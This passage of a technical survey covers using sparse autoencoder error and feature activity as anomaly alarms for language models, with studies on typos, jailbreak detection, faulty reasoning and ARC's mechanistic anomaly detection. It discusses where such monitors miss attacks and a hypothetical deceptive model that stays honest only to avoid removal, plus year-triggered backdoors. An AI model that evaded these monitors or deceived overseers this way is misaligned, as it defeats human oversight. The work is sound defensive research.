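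A monitor could subtract the predicted error norm from the actual one and raise an alarm only when the error is larger than predicted. This might work, but if an attack pushes the activation far along the direction a, the predicted error rises with the actual one, and the subtraction could cancel a real warning. The result from Engels and colleagues shows that a large error is weak evidence of novelty, but they did not test attacks or unfamiliar data, so novelty may still affect the error.

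### Features not yet learned, linear error and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues use the matrix B to split the error into a linear error, Bx, and a nonlinear error, e − Bx. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider at the same L0. The total error shrank, so the reduction must have come from the linear part. They attribute it to absent features, concepts that a small dictionary lacks and a larger one learns.

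They then extended the trend to SAEs wider than any that exist. The predicted total error levels off above the constant nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain however wide the SAE became.

| Part of the error | Predictable from the activation by a linear map? | In a wider SAE | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Yes | Shrinks | Concepts not yet in the dictionary |
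| Remaining linear error | Yes | Persists | Dense structure that a few directions can't capture |
| Nonlinear error | No | Roughly constant | Mistakes that the SAE itself introduces |

In the earlier example, 2c is an absent feature and 0.5a is a mistake that the SAE introduced.

The sources in the last column are a hypothesis, and the evidence for them is mixed. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear errors of an existing one. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both differences fit the hypothesis, but they are small.

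They also tested the method on artificial activations whose features they knew, adding noise either to the activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimates of dense structure and of mistakes introduced by the SAE correlated with the noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions instead of real SAE features.

If nonlinear error consists of the SAE's own mistakes, as hypothesized, a better encoder should reduce it. But when Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best strengths, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5% while the nonlinear part barely changed. The hypothesis could still be true if the mistakes lie mainly in the learned directions, which the search didn't alter.

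A monitor can't discard the nonlinear error as noise. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, the language model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. The linear part doesn't isolate anything suspicious either. A concept that was not in the SAE's training data would most naturally show up as an absent feature, but so would every ordinary concept that is too rare for the dictionary.

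### How much the error disturbs the network

The error norm measures only the size of an error, but the network may be far more sensitive to some errors than to others of the same size. In March 2024 the researcher Wes Gurnee reported an example in GPT-2 small. He replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and grows as they differ. He then replaced the same activations with random points at the same distance from the original. Across 2 million tokens, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the SAE reconstructions as for the random points, depending on the layer.

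The gap remained when he altered only one token in each text, so many small errors adding up did not fully explain it. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the output of attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens), where the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the network needs.

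Alternatively, the random changes may have been unusually harmless. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A small change in a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost all the directions that later layers respond to, so it has little effect.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with a fairer comparison. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and shifted the original activation along the difference between the two in each pair. The shift was still random, but it favoured directions in which real activations vary. Earlier work had moved the original activation towards another one, but this partly subtracts the original, and that subtraction has a large effect of its own.

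In layer 6, SAE errors disturbed the predictions about as much as these random changes of equal length. Using differences between pairs of real activations gave much the same result. The match was looser in some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) offers some support for the general point. It found that the model reacts more to changes towards activations it generated than to changes in random directions.

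SAE errors are probably not pathological, but they do affect the output, in a way that resembles the effect of the difference between two real activations. Lee and Heimersheim also found that, for ordinary SAEs, errors of the same norm disturbed the output more when the SAE was sparser (had a lower L0). Error norms from SAEs with different sparsity are therefore not directly comparable as measures of severity.

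### Error nodes in circuit graphs

Researchers also encounter the error when they try to trace how a model produces an output. They draw a circuit graph whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how strongly each feature influences later ones. Features alone do not reproduce the model's behaviour, so the graph also includes error nodes for the computation that the features do not capture.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a common way of doing this. The method replaces each of the model's MLPs (the parts of a layer that process tokens one at a time) with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparse features to predict the MLP's output, and then adds back the difference between the real and predicted outputs. The patched model behaves exactly like the original, but only on the prompt that supplied the differences. Error nodes in these graphs have outgoing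 arrows but no incoming ones, so a reader can see what an error influences but not what produced it.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely an approximation of Llama-2-7B-chat matched the original model with and without error nodes. On 10 samples, the mean KL divergence from the original was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them, which means that the approximation failed completely when they were removed.

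This is less informative about SAE-style error than it looks. Error nodes guarantee a close match by design because they restore whatever is missing. The transcoders also had only 4,096 features each, no more than the number of dimensions in the activation, whereas dictionaries usually have several times as many features as dimensions. Wagle and colleagues also used the error nodes to cover attention and other components that the transcoders don't model, so deleting those nodes removed much more than the transcoders' own errors.

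A more detailed experiment on Gemma 2 2B looked at what error nodes contribute to subject-verb agreement. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to choose a plural verb to agree with "girls". The researchers used a faithfulness score, which is 1 when a set of nodes reproduces the full model's preference for the correct verb and 0 when it does no better than a model with every node set to its average value. When they set the residual-stream error nodes at the last word to their averages in all but the final two layers, faithfulness dropped to 0.13.

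They guessed that the errors held unfinished steps of a computation spread over several layers, and that the SAEs could capture only the finished result. If the earlier errors served only to build the "plural subject" feature that appears at layer 18, restoring that feature's normal value should repair the damage. Restoring it alone was not enough, but restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to roughly 0.8. Much of what the errors contribute apparently passes through those features, although the experiment can't rule out other routes.

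The errors might contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. But verb agreement is extremely common, so it would be odd for a dozen SAEs in a row to miss the same features. The errors might instead contain a redundant mechanism left over from earlier in training, but removing a backup should not do so much damage.

Swapping in the error values from a matching sentence with a singular subject shifts the model towards the singular verb, so the errors must hold some information about the particular sentence. Removing the errors could do harm because that information is lost, or because it leaves an activation unlike any that the later layers normally receive. The second explanation would work even if the errors held no useful information, and it fits the idea that nonlinear error consists of the SAE's own mistakes, which the error node cancels out. Both explanations could be partly right,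 and repeating the experiment separately for linear and nonlinear error would help to decide between them.

Whichever explanation is correct, the model depends on the error to get the verb right in an ordinary sentence, so heavy reliance on error nodes is not by itself a sign of trouble.

### New to the SAE or new to the network

The dictionary can lack a concept that the network handles well. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features covered only about 60% of them.

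O'Neill and colleagues tested this gap on a larger scale. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (50 million tokens), and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google had trained on broad text. On medical text, the specialized SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity. Their error was also harder to predict with a linear map, as expected if it contained fewer features that the SAEs had failed to learn.

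The network and its activations were the same in both cases, so the part of the error that disappeared was there because the general SAE had used its features for other things, not because of anything strange in how Gemma handles medicine. A monitor built on that SAE would tend to score doctors' questions too high.

The size of the gain may not carry over to other medical writing. Most of the training examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues gave all of the examples the same format. The SAEs may therefore have needed fewer features than they would for messier text.

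Dorrell found signs of the same mismatch in an SAE for GPT-2 small trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The relationships between features that an ideal dictionary must satisfy held on that text and on English Wikipedia, but not on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code. The error on code also contained structure that the dictionary could usefully have captured. The clearest cases involved whitespace, which matters much more in code than in prose.

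A builder who knows which subjects cause false alarms can extend the dictionary. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) leaves the original SAE and its features unchanged and trains a second SAE on the errors the first makes in a chosen subject. Adding the two outputs gives a better reconstruction. A monitor could then use only the error that remains after both SAEs.

The same procedure is a rough test of where an error comes from. If a second SAE can learn to reconstruct much of the error, the network represents the material in a regular way and the first SAE lacked the features for it. The test needs a lot of similar text, so it can explain a recurring false alarm but not a single strange prompt.

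Passing this test doesn't make the material safe. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on general text had no features for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chats did. Refusal is a learned behaviour, and so is a backdoor, which appears only in response to a trigger. Either could be unfamiliar to the SAE but familiar to the network. Text full of typos, however, may be unfamiliar to both and still be harmless. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that such text raised the error of an SAE for GPT-2.

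## Detecting shifts, jailbreaks and faulty reasoning from sparse autoencoder error

An SAE learns its dictionary from a dataset, so it has a feature for an anomaly only if that anomaly was in the dataset. Safety teams worry most about anomalies that nobody has collected yet, so one could argue that SAEs can't detect anomalies at all. But an SAE should reconstruct an anomaly badly when its dictionary has no feature for it, and the resulting large error can serve as the signal.

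The reply is right that an alarm doesn't need a feature for the danger, but its assumption that a dictionary can't approximate what it never learned is not always true. A large dictionary may contain some combination of familiar features that comes close to an unfamiliar activation. The error then stays small, and the only trace of the anomaly is that the SAE used more features than usual, or an odd mixture of them.

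Chen and colleagues' experiment is a fair test of the reply because they trained their SAEs only on safe examples. On LLaMA3 8B, the residual caught some unsafe examples but missed more than half of them at a usable threshold. An SAE's error can therefore respond to material absent from its training data, though not reliably. The typical size of an activation also differed between models by a factor of up to 34, and two of the models needed a heavier sparsity penalty, so a penalty or error threshold that works on one model may be useless on another.

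### What sparsity might add

If poor reconstruction is the signal, an ordinary autoencoder might provide it just as well as an SAE. An ordinary autoencoder compresses the activation into a short list of numbers instead of a long, sparse one. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, points out that PCA achieves the lowest possible reconstruction error when the encoder and decoder are both linear. The squared error of the best linear autoencoder is therefore the Q statistic, so an SAE has to outperform a method that chemical engineers have used for decades.

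SAE error could reveal an anomaly that PCA error misses when the trusted data follow a rule about which directions can be active together. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and every trusted activation lies along one of the three axes, with varying strength. PCA has to keep all three directions to reconstruct the trusted data, so it also reconstructs every other point perfectly. An SAE with one feature per axis and a limit of one active feature can't reconstruct the point (5, 5, 0). It keeps one of the two 5s and leaves a squared error of 25.

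If the same SAE has a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit on active features, it can activate two features and reconstruct the point with almost no error. The unusual point then shows up in the number of active features instead of the error. A nonlinear autoencoder with a narrow middle layer might also learn the rule, so the example shows only that sparsity can help. Experiments have to determine whether it does.

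### The energy score

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues built an alarm that covers both possibilities. They reasoned that an unfamiliar input could raise the SAE's error, the number of features it needs, or both. Their energy score, which is unrelated to the energy score computed from a classifier's logits, is

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ fᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

In the first term, s is the median error on the SAE's training data. In the second, fᵢ is the strength of feature i and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which it is active. Rarer features get more weight. A feature with a strength of 2 adds 2 × ln 999 = 13.8 to the score if it is active on one example in a thousand, but only 2 × ln 9 = 4.4 if it is active on one in ten. A feature that is active on half the examples adds nothing, and a more common one lowers the score.

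The score requires an SAE whose number of active features can vary, so Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, rather than TopK SAEs.

Most of their tests used a small language model that they trained from scratch, because it is hard to find text that is truly unfamiliar to a large one. The model was a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of typos. It read one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text split into tokens. The researchers chose a share of the words and put one typo in each by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing the capitalization.

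The number of distinct features active over a text rose by nearly 30% at layer 6 when every word had a typo. The mean energy score rose from 527.9 on clean children's stories to 568.7 on the same stories with typos in half the words. Unfamiliar styles also scored higher, with means of 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare, so correctly spelled Shakespeare looked more anomalous than the misspelled stories.

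### How much of the score is residual

Suresh and colleagues chose the divisor s to put the two terms on a similar scale, but the published numbers don't fit that aim. In the printed formula, the error term is divided by its median, so it is close to 1 for a typical training token. If it also averages about 1 on clean stories, the features supply the other 527 points, or 99.8% of the score.

The error term probably doesn't explain the change in the score by itself either. Typos in half the words raised the mean score by 40.8. For the error term alone to cause that rise, the average squared error would have to grow to about 42 times its usual size, which seems unlikely when the stories are the same except for the typos.

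The code may differ from the printed formula. If s is an average over the activation's 512 numbers while the numerator is a sum over them, the error term would be about 512 for a typical token. Nearly the whole score would then be residual, and it would be close to the observed 527.9. However, the result for Llama 3.1 8B counts against this explanation. That model's activations have 4,096 numbers, so the same mismatch would give a typical error term of about 4,096, but Suresh and colleagues found a mean score of only 771.8 on clean stories. The comparison isn't decisive, because those stories may be unusually easy to reconstruct.

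Suresh and colleagues report results only for the sum of the error term and the feature term. Running the detector with each term alone would show how much each contributes. They do observe that unfamiliar text often raises both the error and the number of active features. Still, if the formula is correct as printed, the energy score almost entirely measures which features are active, so its successes are not evidence that SAE error is a good warning signal.

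### How well it detects typos

The alarm works well on this test. The table shows the AUROC for separating clean stories from stories with typos. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Almost any method works on texts with 80% typos, so the 20% column is more informative. There, the energy score does modestly better than the Mahalanobis distance. The two scores' rankings of the texts with 20% typos were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so combining the scores might work better than using either alone.

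Suresh and colleagues set the threshold a certain number of standard deviations above the mean score for normal text. These are their results for the 80% case.

| Threshold above the mean | Normal texts flagged | Texts with typos caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 29.7% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 14.8% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 98.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.2% | 88.6% |

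Detection this good is unlikely for milder shifts. If both groups' scores followed bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.815 would mean that a threshold of two standard deviations caught only about 23% of the texts with 20% typos. This assumption is rough, but in the 80% case it gives an estimate of 91% caught at the strictest threshold, fairly close to the actual 88.6%.

The score was otherwise stable. Three SAEs trained from different random starting points gave nearly identical results, even though such SAEs learn different individual features. The alarms from different layers also mostly flagged the same texts as unfamiliar, at least when 80% of the words had typos.

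An experiment with further training suggests that the score measures something about the language model as well as the SAE. This matters because text can be new to the SAE without being new to the language model. Suresh and colleagues sorted texts with typos into ten equal groups by energy score and trained a copy of the small model on each group. When tested on other text with typos, copies trained on high-scoring texts had a loss about 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest-scoring group. The gain was about half as large when they sorted by Mahalanobis distance, and there was almost no gain when they sorted by entropy. If high scores reflected only gaps in the SAE's dictionary, training on high-scoring texts would not have helped more than training on the others.

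### Harmless typos and worse answers

Typos make language models less accurate, though a monitor that treated them as attacks would be a nuisance to people who type quickly or write in a second language. Suresh and colleagues added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 82.1% to 74.9%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although its written reasoning usually contained signs that it had detected typos.

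Some of the accuracy loss may come from models having memorized MMLU, since a typo could disrupt recall of a familiar question. On a version of the exam designed to exclude memorized questions, Llama's accuracy fell less, from 53.7% to 46.3% with typos in 75% of the words, and the number of active features rose by about 10%.

Whether an alarm triggered by typos is false therefore depends on what the alarm is for. Someone watching for attacks would want to ignore typos, but a garbled question gives the operator of a medical chatbot good reason to distrust the answer, whatever the user intended. The chatbot could ask the user to confirm the question, but blocking the account would make no sense. The operator can't choose the right response from an energy score alone, because both malicious and misspelled prompts can raise it.

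The results also don't show whether the score predicts which individual answers will be wrong. Average accuracy falls and average feature counts rise as the researchers add typos, but typos could cause both changes even if the questions with the highest scores aren't the ones the model gets wrong.

### The jailbreak test

Suresh and colleagues also tested whether successful jailbreaks look less familiar than failed ones. They gave 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, to Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model judged the responses, rating 4,571 of the prompts as successful and 5,367 as failed. The researchers then ran the activation at the last token of each prompt through a public SAE.

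Successful prompts activated more features overall than failed ones. Of the 100 features most strongly correlated with success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and failed prompts activated 5.3. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting features for their correlation with success almost guarantees a difference.

The detector was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around ordinary examples and treats anything outside it as anomalous. Its only input was the count of additional active features, with no error term. It classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly, catching 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagging 32.0% of the failed ones. Always guessing "failed" would have been right 54% of the time.

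This test doesn't measure how well the alarm would work in use, because a monitor has to separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests and the comparison included no ordinary requests. Many of the prompts wrap a request in elaborate fiction, such as a noir film with a private investigator who ignores all rules. Such fiction might activate many features whether or not the request is harmful, so a novelist's harmless request might set off the alarm just as easily. The SAE was also trained on a million real chatbot conversations, which may well have included jailbreaks, so the test doesn't show whether an SAE can detect something absent from its training data.

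Suresh and colleagues then used the same features to make the model harder to jailbreak. They trained small additions to its attention layers so that, on successful jailbreaks, its feature strengths moved towards their average on failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 46% to 7%. The model's MMLU accuracy dropped by 0.09%, and it refused 3.0% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 3.5%.

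This defence is impressive, but it only weakly supports the idea that jailbreaks work by being unfamiliar. The average activation on a failed jailbreak is roughly the state of a model about to refuse, so training towards that state should produce refusals even if the successful prompts were familiar. The training also needed thousands of prompts labelled as successes or failures, whereas an alarm based on residuals is supposed to work without such labels.

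### Alarms that ignore the error

A detector may not need the error if unfamiliar inputs show up in the features. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe such a detector for images, called SAID. They train SAEs on several layers of an image classifier and then discard the decoders, so there is no reconstruction error to measure. For each class, they store the average strength of each feature at each layer. To score a new image, they compute the cosine similarity at each layer between its feature strengths and the stored averages for the class the network predicts, then average the similarities over the layers. A low score means the image is unfamiliar.

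SAID was tested on two ImageNet classifiers with eight datasets of unfamiliar images. On ViT, its average AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis, the best of seven other methods. On ResNet-50, SAID narrowly beat ViM, 0.896 to 0.893, but ViM let slightly fewer unfamiliar images through at the usual threshold.

Much of SAID's advantage on ViT comes from images that look nothing like ordinary photographs: handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, medical scans and close-ups of textures. On the other four datasets it averaged 0.873, barely above the 0.870 of RMDS, an adjusted version of the Mahalanobis distance. With ResNet-50, SAID also did badly on one of these four, SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble those in ImageNet. It scored 0.643 there, compared with 0.725 for a method based on the highest logit.

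SAID's results also bear on whether sparsity helps. When Karmacharya and colleagues varied the number of active features on ViT, performance improved as the number rose and levelled off only at around 448. Their SAEs for ViT have 2,048 features, so the best settings leave roughly a fifth of them active on every image, which is not very sparse. The features may still help a person reviewing an alarm, because a vision-language model rated those active on familiar images as describing the picture more accurately than those active on unfamiliar ones.

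Another kind of anomaly involves only familiar features, but in an unfamiliar order. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) looked for it in the Gemma 2 models in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. They wanted to keep a specialized assistant on its own subject, so they treated off-topic text as anomalous. They averaged the SAE features over the tokens of a text, removed features common in all kinds of text, and kept the ten strongest at each layer. They then recorded which features at one layer appeared together with which features at the next, using only on-topic text.

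A simple version of the detector checks how many of a new text's features, or pairs of features in adjacent layers, are on record. Checking single features gave an average AUROC of 0.845 over 12 pairs of datasets, and checking feature pairs gave 0.916, so the pairs evidently carry information that the individual features lack. Extending the record to three layers did not help further. With the threshold set to accept 95% of on-topic texts, the pair check still accepted 39% of the off-topic ones.

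The method performed poorly, especially with the smaller Gemma model, on CLINC150, a set of requests sorted into 150 narrow categories such as particular banking queries. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to a dictionary so coarse that different requests activate the same features. If they are right, the details that distinguish those requests may be in the SAE error, which their method discards, but they didn't test this.

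### What happens when the error is dropped

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) tested the value of sparse autoencoder error in factory inspection. The study started from PatchCore, a defect detector that divides a photograph into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and finds the most similar patch in a store of normal images. The difference between the two patches' vectors is already a residual, and its length measures how anomalous the patch is.

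De Santis and colleagues trained an SAE to reconstruct these differences instead of the original vectors. They wanted to separate real defects in a residual from harmless variation, such as a reflection or a change of background. A multimodal language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each SAE feature "anomaly", "distractor" or "uncertain" based on example patches. The researchers then amplified the anomaly features, set the distractors to zero, rebuilt the patch vectors and ran PatchCore again.

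A vector can be rebuilt with or without the SAE's error. The main experiments included the error because a dictionary learned from a few known defects will lack features for other kinds of defect, and evidence of those would be in the error. The reply to the argument that SAEs can't detect anomalies uses the same reasoning. The table shows the average AUROC over 40 types of object.

| What PatchCore receives | Without editing | With distractors removed and anomalies amplified |
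|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction plus error | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| SAE reconstruction only | 0.837 | 0.855 |
| Error only | 0.870 | not applicable |

Dropping the error lowered performance by more than the editing could recover. The error alone performed almost as well as the complete residual. The features and the error must contain much of the same information about defects, since each works fairly well without the other.

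Most of the signal is in the error partly because the error is so large. Each SAE had only 64 features, of which four could be active at once, and was trained on a median of 20 images per type of object. On test images, the average cosine similarity between the residual and its reconstruction was only 0.50 to 0.55. At a cosine of 0.55, the error must contain at least 70% of the squared length of the residual. A large SAE on a language model might leave much less of its input in the error.

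The editing is a way to remove nuisance variation from a residual. It helped more on three further types of object, photographed with varying lighting, positions and backgrounds, where it raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.660. But the method needs some images of real defects, both to train the SAE and to choose how much to amplify. When the patch vectors came from WideResNet, the average effect on five types of object was slightly negative.

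### Faulty reasoning and circuit graphs

A model can also go wrong on a perfectly ordinary prompt. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to detect mistakes in the steps that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes out while solving a problem. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), works like this:

1. Replace each of the model's MLPs with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, of which 128 can be active at once.
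2. Draw a circuit graph for the last token of a reasoning step, tracing influence backwards from the predicted next token.
3. Keep the nodes and arrows responsible for about 80% of the influence.
4. Summarize the graph as a list of statistics, such as the number of active features, their strengths, and how densely the arrows connect them.
5. Feed the statistics to a classifier trained on steps labelled correct or incorrect.

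Unlike an alarm fitted only to normal data, CRV needs examples of mistakes for its last step. Zhao and colleagues took these from logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For the logic and arithmetic, they kept a label only when a computer check and a larger language model agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the language model. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation on a wrong number counts as correct.

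| Task | Incorrect steps | Best other method (AUROC) | CRV (AUROC) | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 79.6% |

On every task, CRV beat all ten alternatives, which included measures of the model's confidence and probes on its activations. The probes did surprisingly badly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56, so CRV's margin over them may reflect weak probes as well as informative graphs.

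Even the arithmetic result would be hard to use because mistakes are so rare. In 1,000 steps with about 12 mistakes, a threshold that caught 11 of them would also flag about 366 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues see CRV as a tool for studying how reasoning fails rather than as a practical monitor, because drawing a graph for every step takes far too much computation.

In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before finishing the sum inside the brackets. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually strong feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and let the model continue from the same point, it added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. The transcoder had learned the feature that caused this mistake, so the cause was visible without looking at the transcoder's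 error.

CRV's statistics include the number of error nodes left in the graph and their total and average influence on the output. These should be useful if mistakes tend to involve computation outside the dictionary. But Zhao and colleagues removed statistics only in large groups. On arithmetic, removing the group for the strength and influence of nodes lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.883, and removing the group for overall counts and the model's confidence instead lowered it to 0.896. Both groups contain error-node statistics among many others, so the error-node statistics might account for much of the loss or none of it.

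It is also doubtful that an alarm fitted only to correct steps could do the same job. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the statistics to two dimensions with PCA, the incorrect steps formed a dense cluster inside the region occupied by correct ones. The projection may hide differences, but if the full data look similar, most mistakes resemble ordinary reasoning, and an alarm based on distance from the average correct step would miss them. CRV can find them because it learns from labelled mistakes, but what it learns hardly transfers between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.551 on arithmetic. Training on all three tasks together restored the scores to 0.706 on GSM8K and 0.905 on arithmetic, but this requires labelled mistakes from every task the model will face.

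## Flagging unusual internal reasons: mechanistic anomaly detection

Without the labelled mistakes that CRV needs, an alarm for faulty reasoning would need an explanation of how the model produces good outputs on trusted data. It would then flag any new output that the explanation doesn't cover, even if the output looks fine. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, made the case for it in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

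### A diamond that looks safe for the wrong reason

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In the trusted data, the diamond always appears on camera because it is in the vault. If the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera tomorrow, it might be predicting that the diamond will be safe or that a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same either way, so inspecting them doesn't reveal which case it is.

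The normal explanation for the picture is that the cameras record light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, they no longer record light from the diamond. Christiano suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while keeping it on camera for the normal reason, since an act that left that reason intact would arguably not be theft.

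Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as the probability that the diamond appears safe. On trusted data, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the alarm has to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons account for. The residual is the part they don't account for.

Mechanistic anomaly detection would measure how unusual the cause of an output is, whereas the detectors described so far measure how unusual an activation is. It would flag ordinary inputs that the model handled abnormally and pass strange ones that it handled normally, which would avoid many false alarms over typos and new topics. This is why Christiano's argument is the strongest general case for residual alarms.

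He hopes the method would also expose a deceptive model that answers honestly in training only because honesty keeps it in use. Its answers in training vary with what it believes, but once it starts deceiving, they vary with its strategy. An explanation of the honest answers should therefore not cover the dishonest ones, even if both involve the same parts of the network.

### Scoring an explanation by its surprise

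The plan needs a definition of "explanation". A mathematical proof is too strict, because it has to allow for every possible interaction between parts of the network, including accidental ones. ARC instead uses heuristic explanations, which treat things as unrelated until someone points out a relationship, and give a best guess on that basis. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate.

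Jacob Hilton describes how to score such explanations in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024):

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The first term counts the details in the explanation that had to be right. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

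Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed two halves of seven gates each, and a final OR gate combines the halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
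| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so after the first observation each of the 256 outputs carries only log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of surprise. The last explanation removes this surprise by showing that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of the two is always TRUE.

The second term is a residual, and the first removes the benefit of shrinking it by memorizing the data. A table listing all 256 outputs would leave no surprise, but the table would take 256 bits, so the total would be no better than with no explanation. A PCA monitor has no such safeguard, so its builder can always make the Q statistic smaller by keeping more directions.

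However, the number of bits an explanation takes depends on the alternatives. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit because Hilton assumes that each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. A real network has no obvious list of alternatives. The formula also scores an explanation of behaviour across many inputs, while an alarm requires a measure of how well the explanation covers one output.

### The state of ARC's programme

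ARC has since turned to more basic problems. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes work on failures too rare to appear in random tests, such as those of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the current work, which centres on the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that analysing a network's weights can predict its average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs. ARC has an algorithm that beats random testing for simple networks with random weights, and has opened a public contest to improve on its methods.

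Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and puts it mostly "on the back burner". He writes that nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

Christiano returned in 2026 to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that the explanations are not much harder to find than the phenomena. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

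The detectors that researchers can run today differ in kind from ARC's plan. Winer's working rule for a mechanistic method is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Mahalanobis distance, PCA and SAEs all break this rule, since they estimate from a sample how activations vary and assume that the pattern holds elsewhere. Experiments with such detectors test whether an easier substitute for an explanation is good enough.

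### Alice, Bob and a faulty rule

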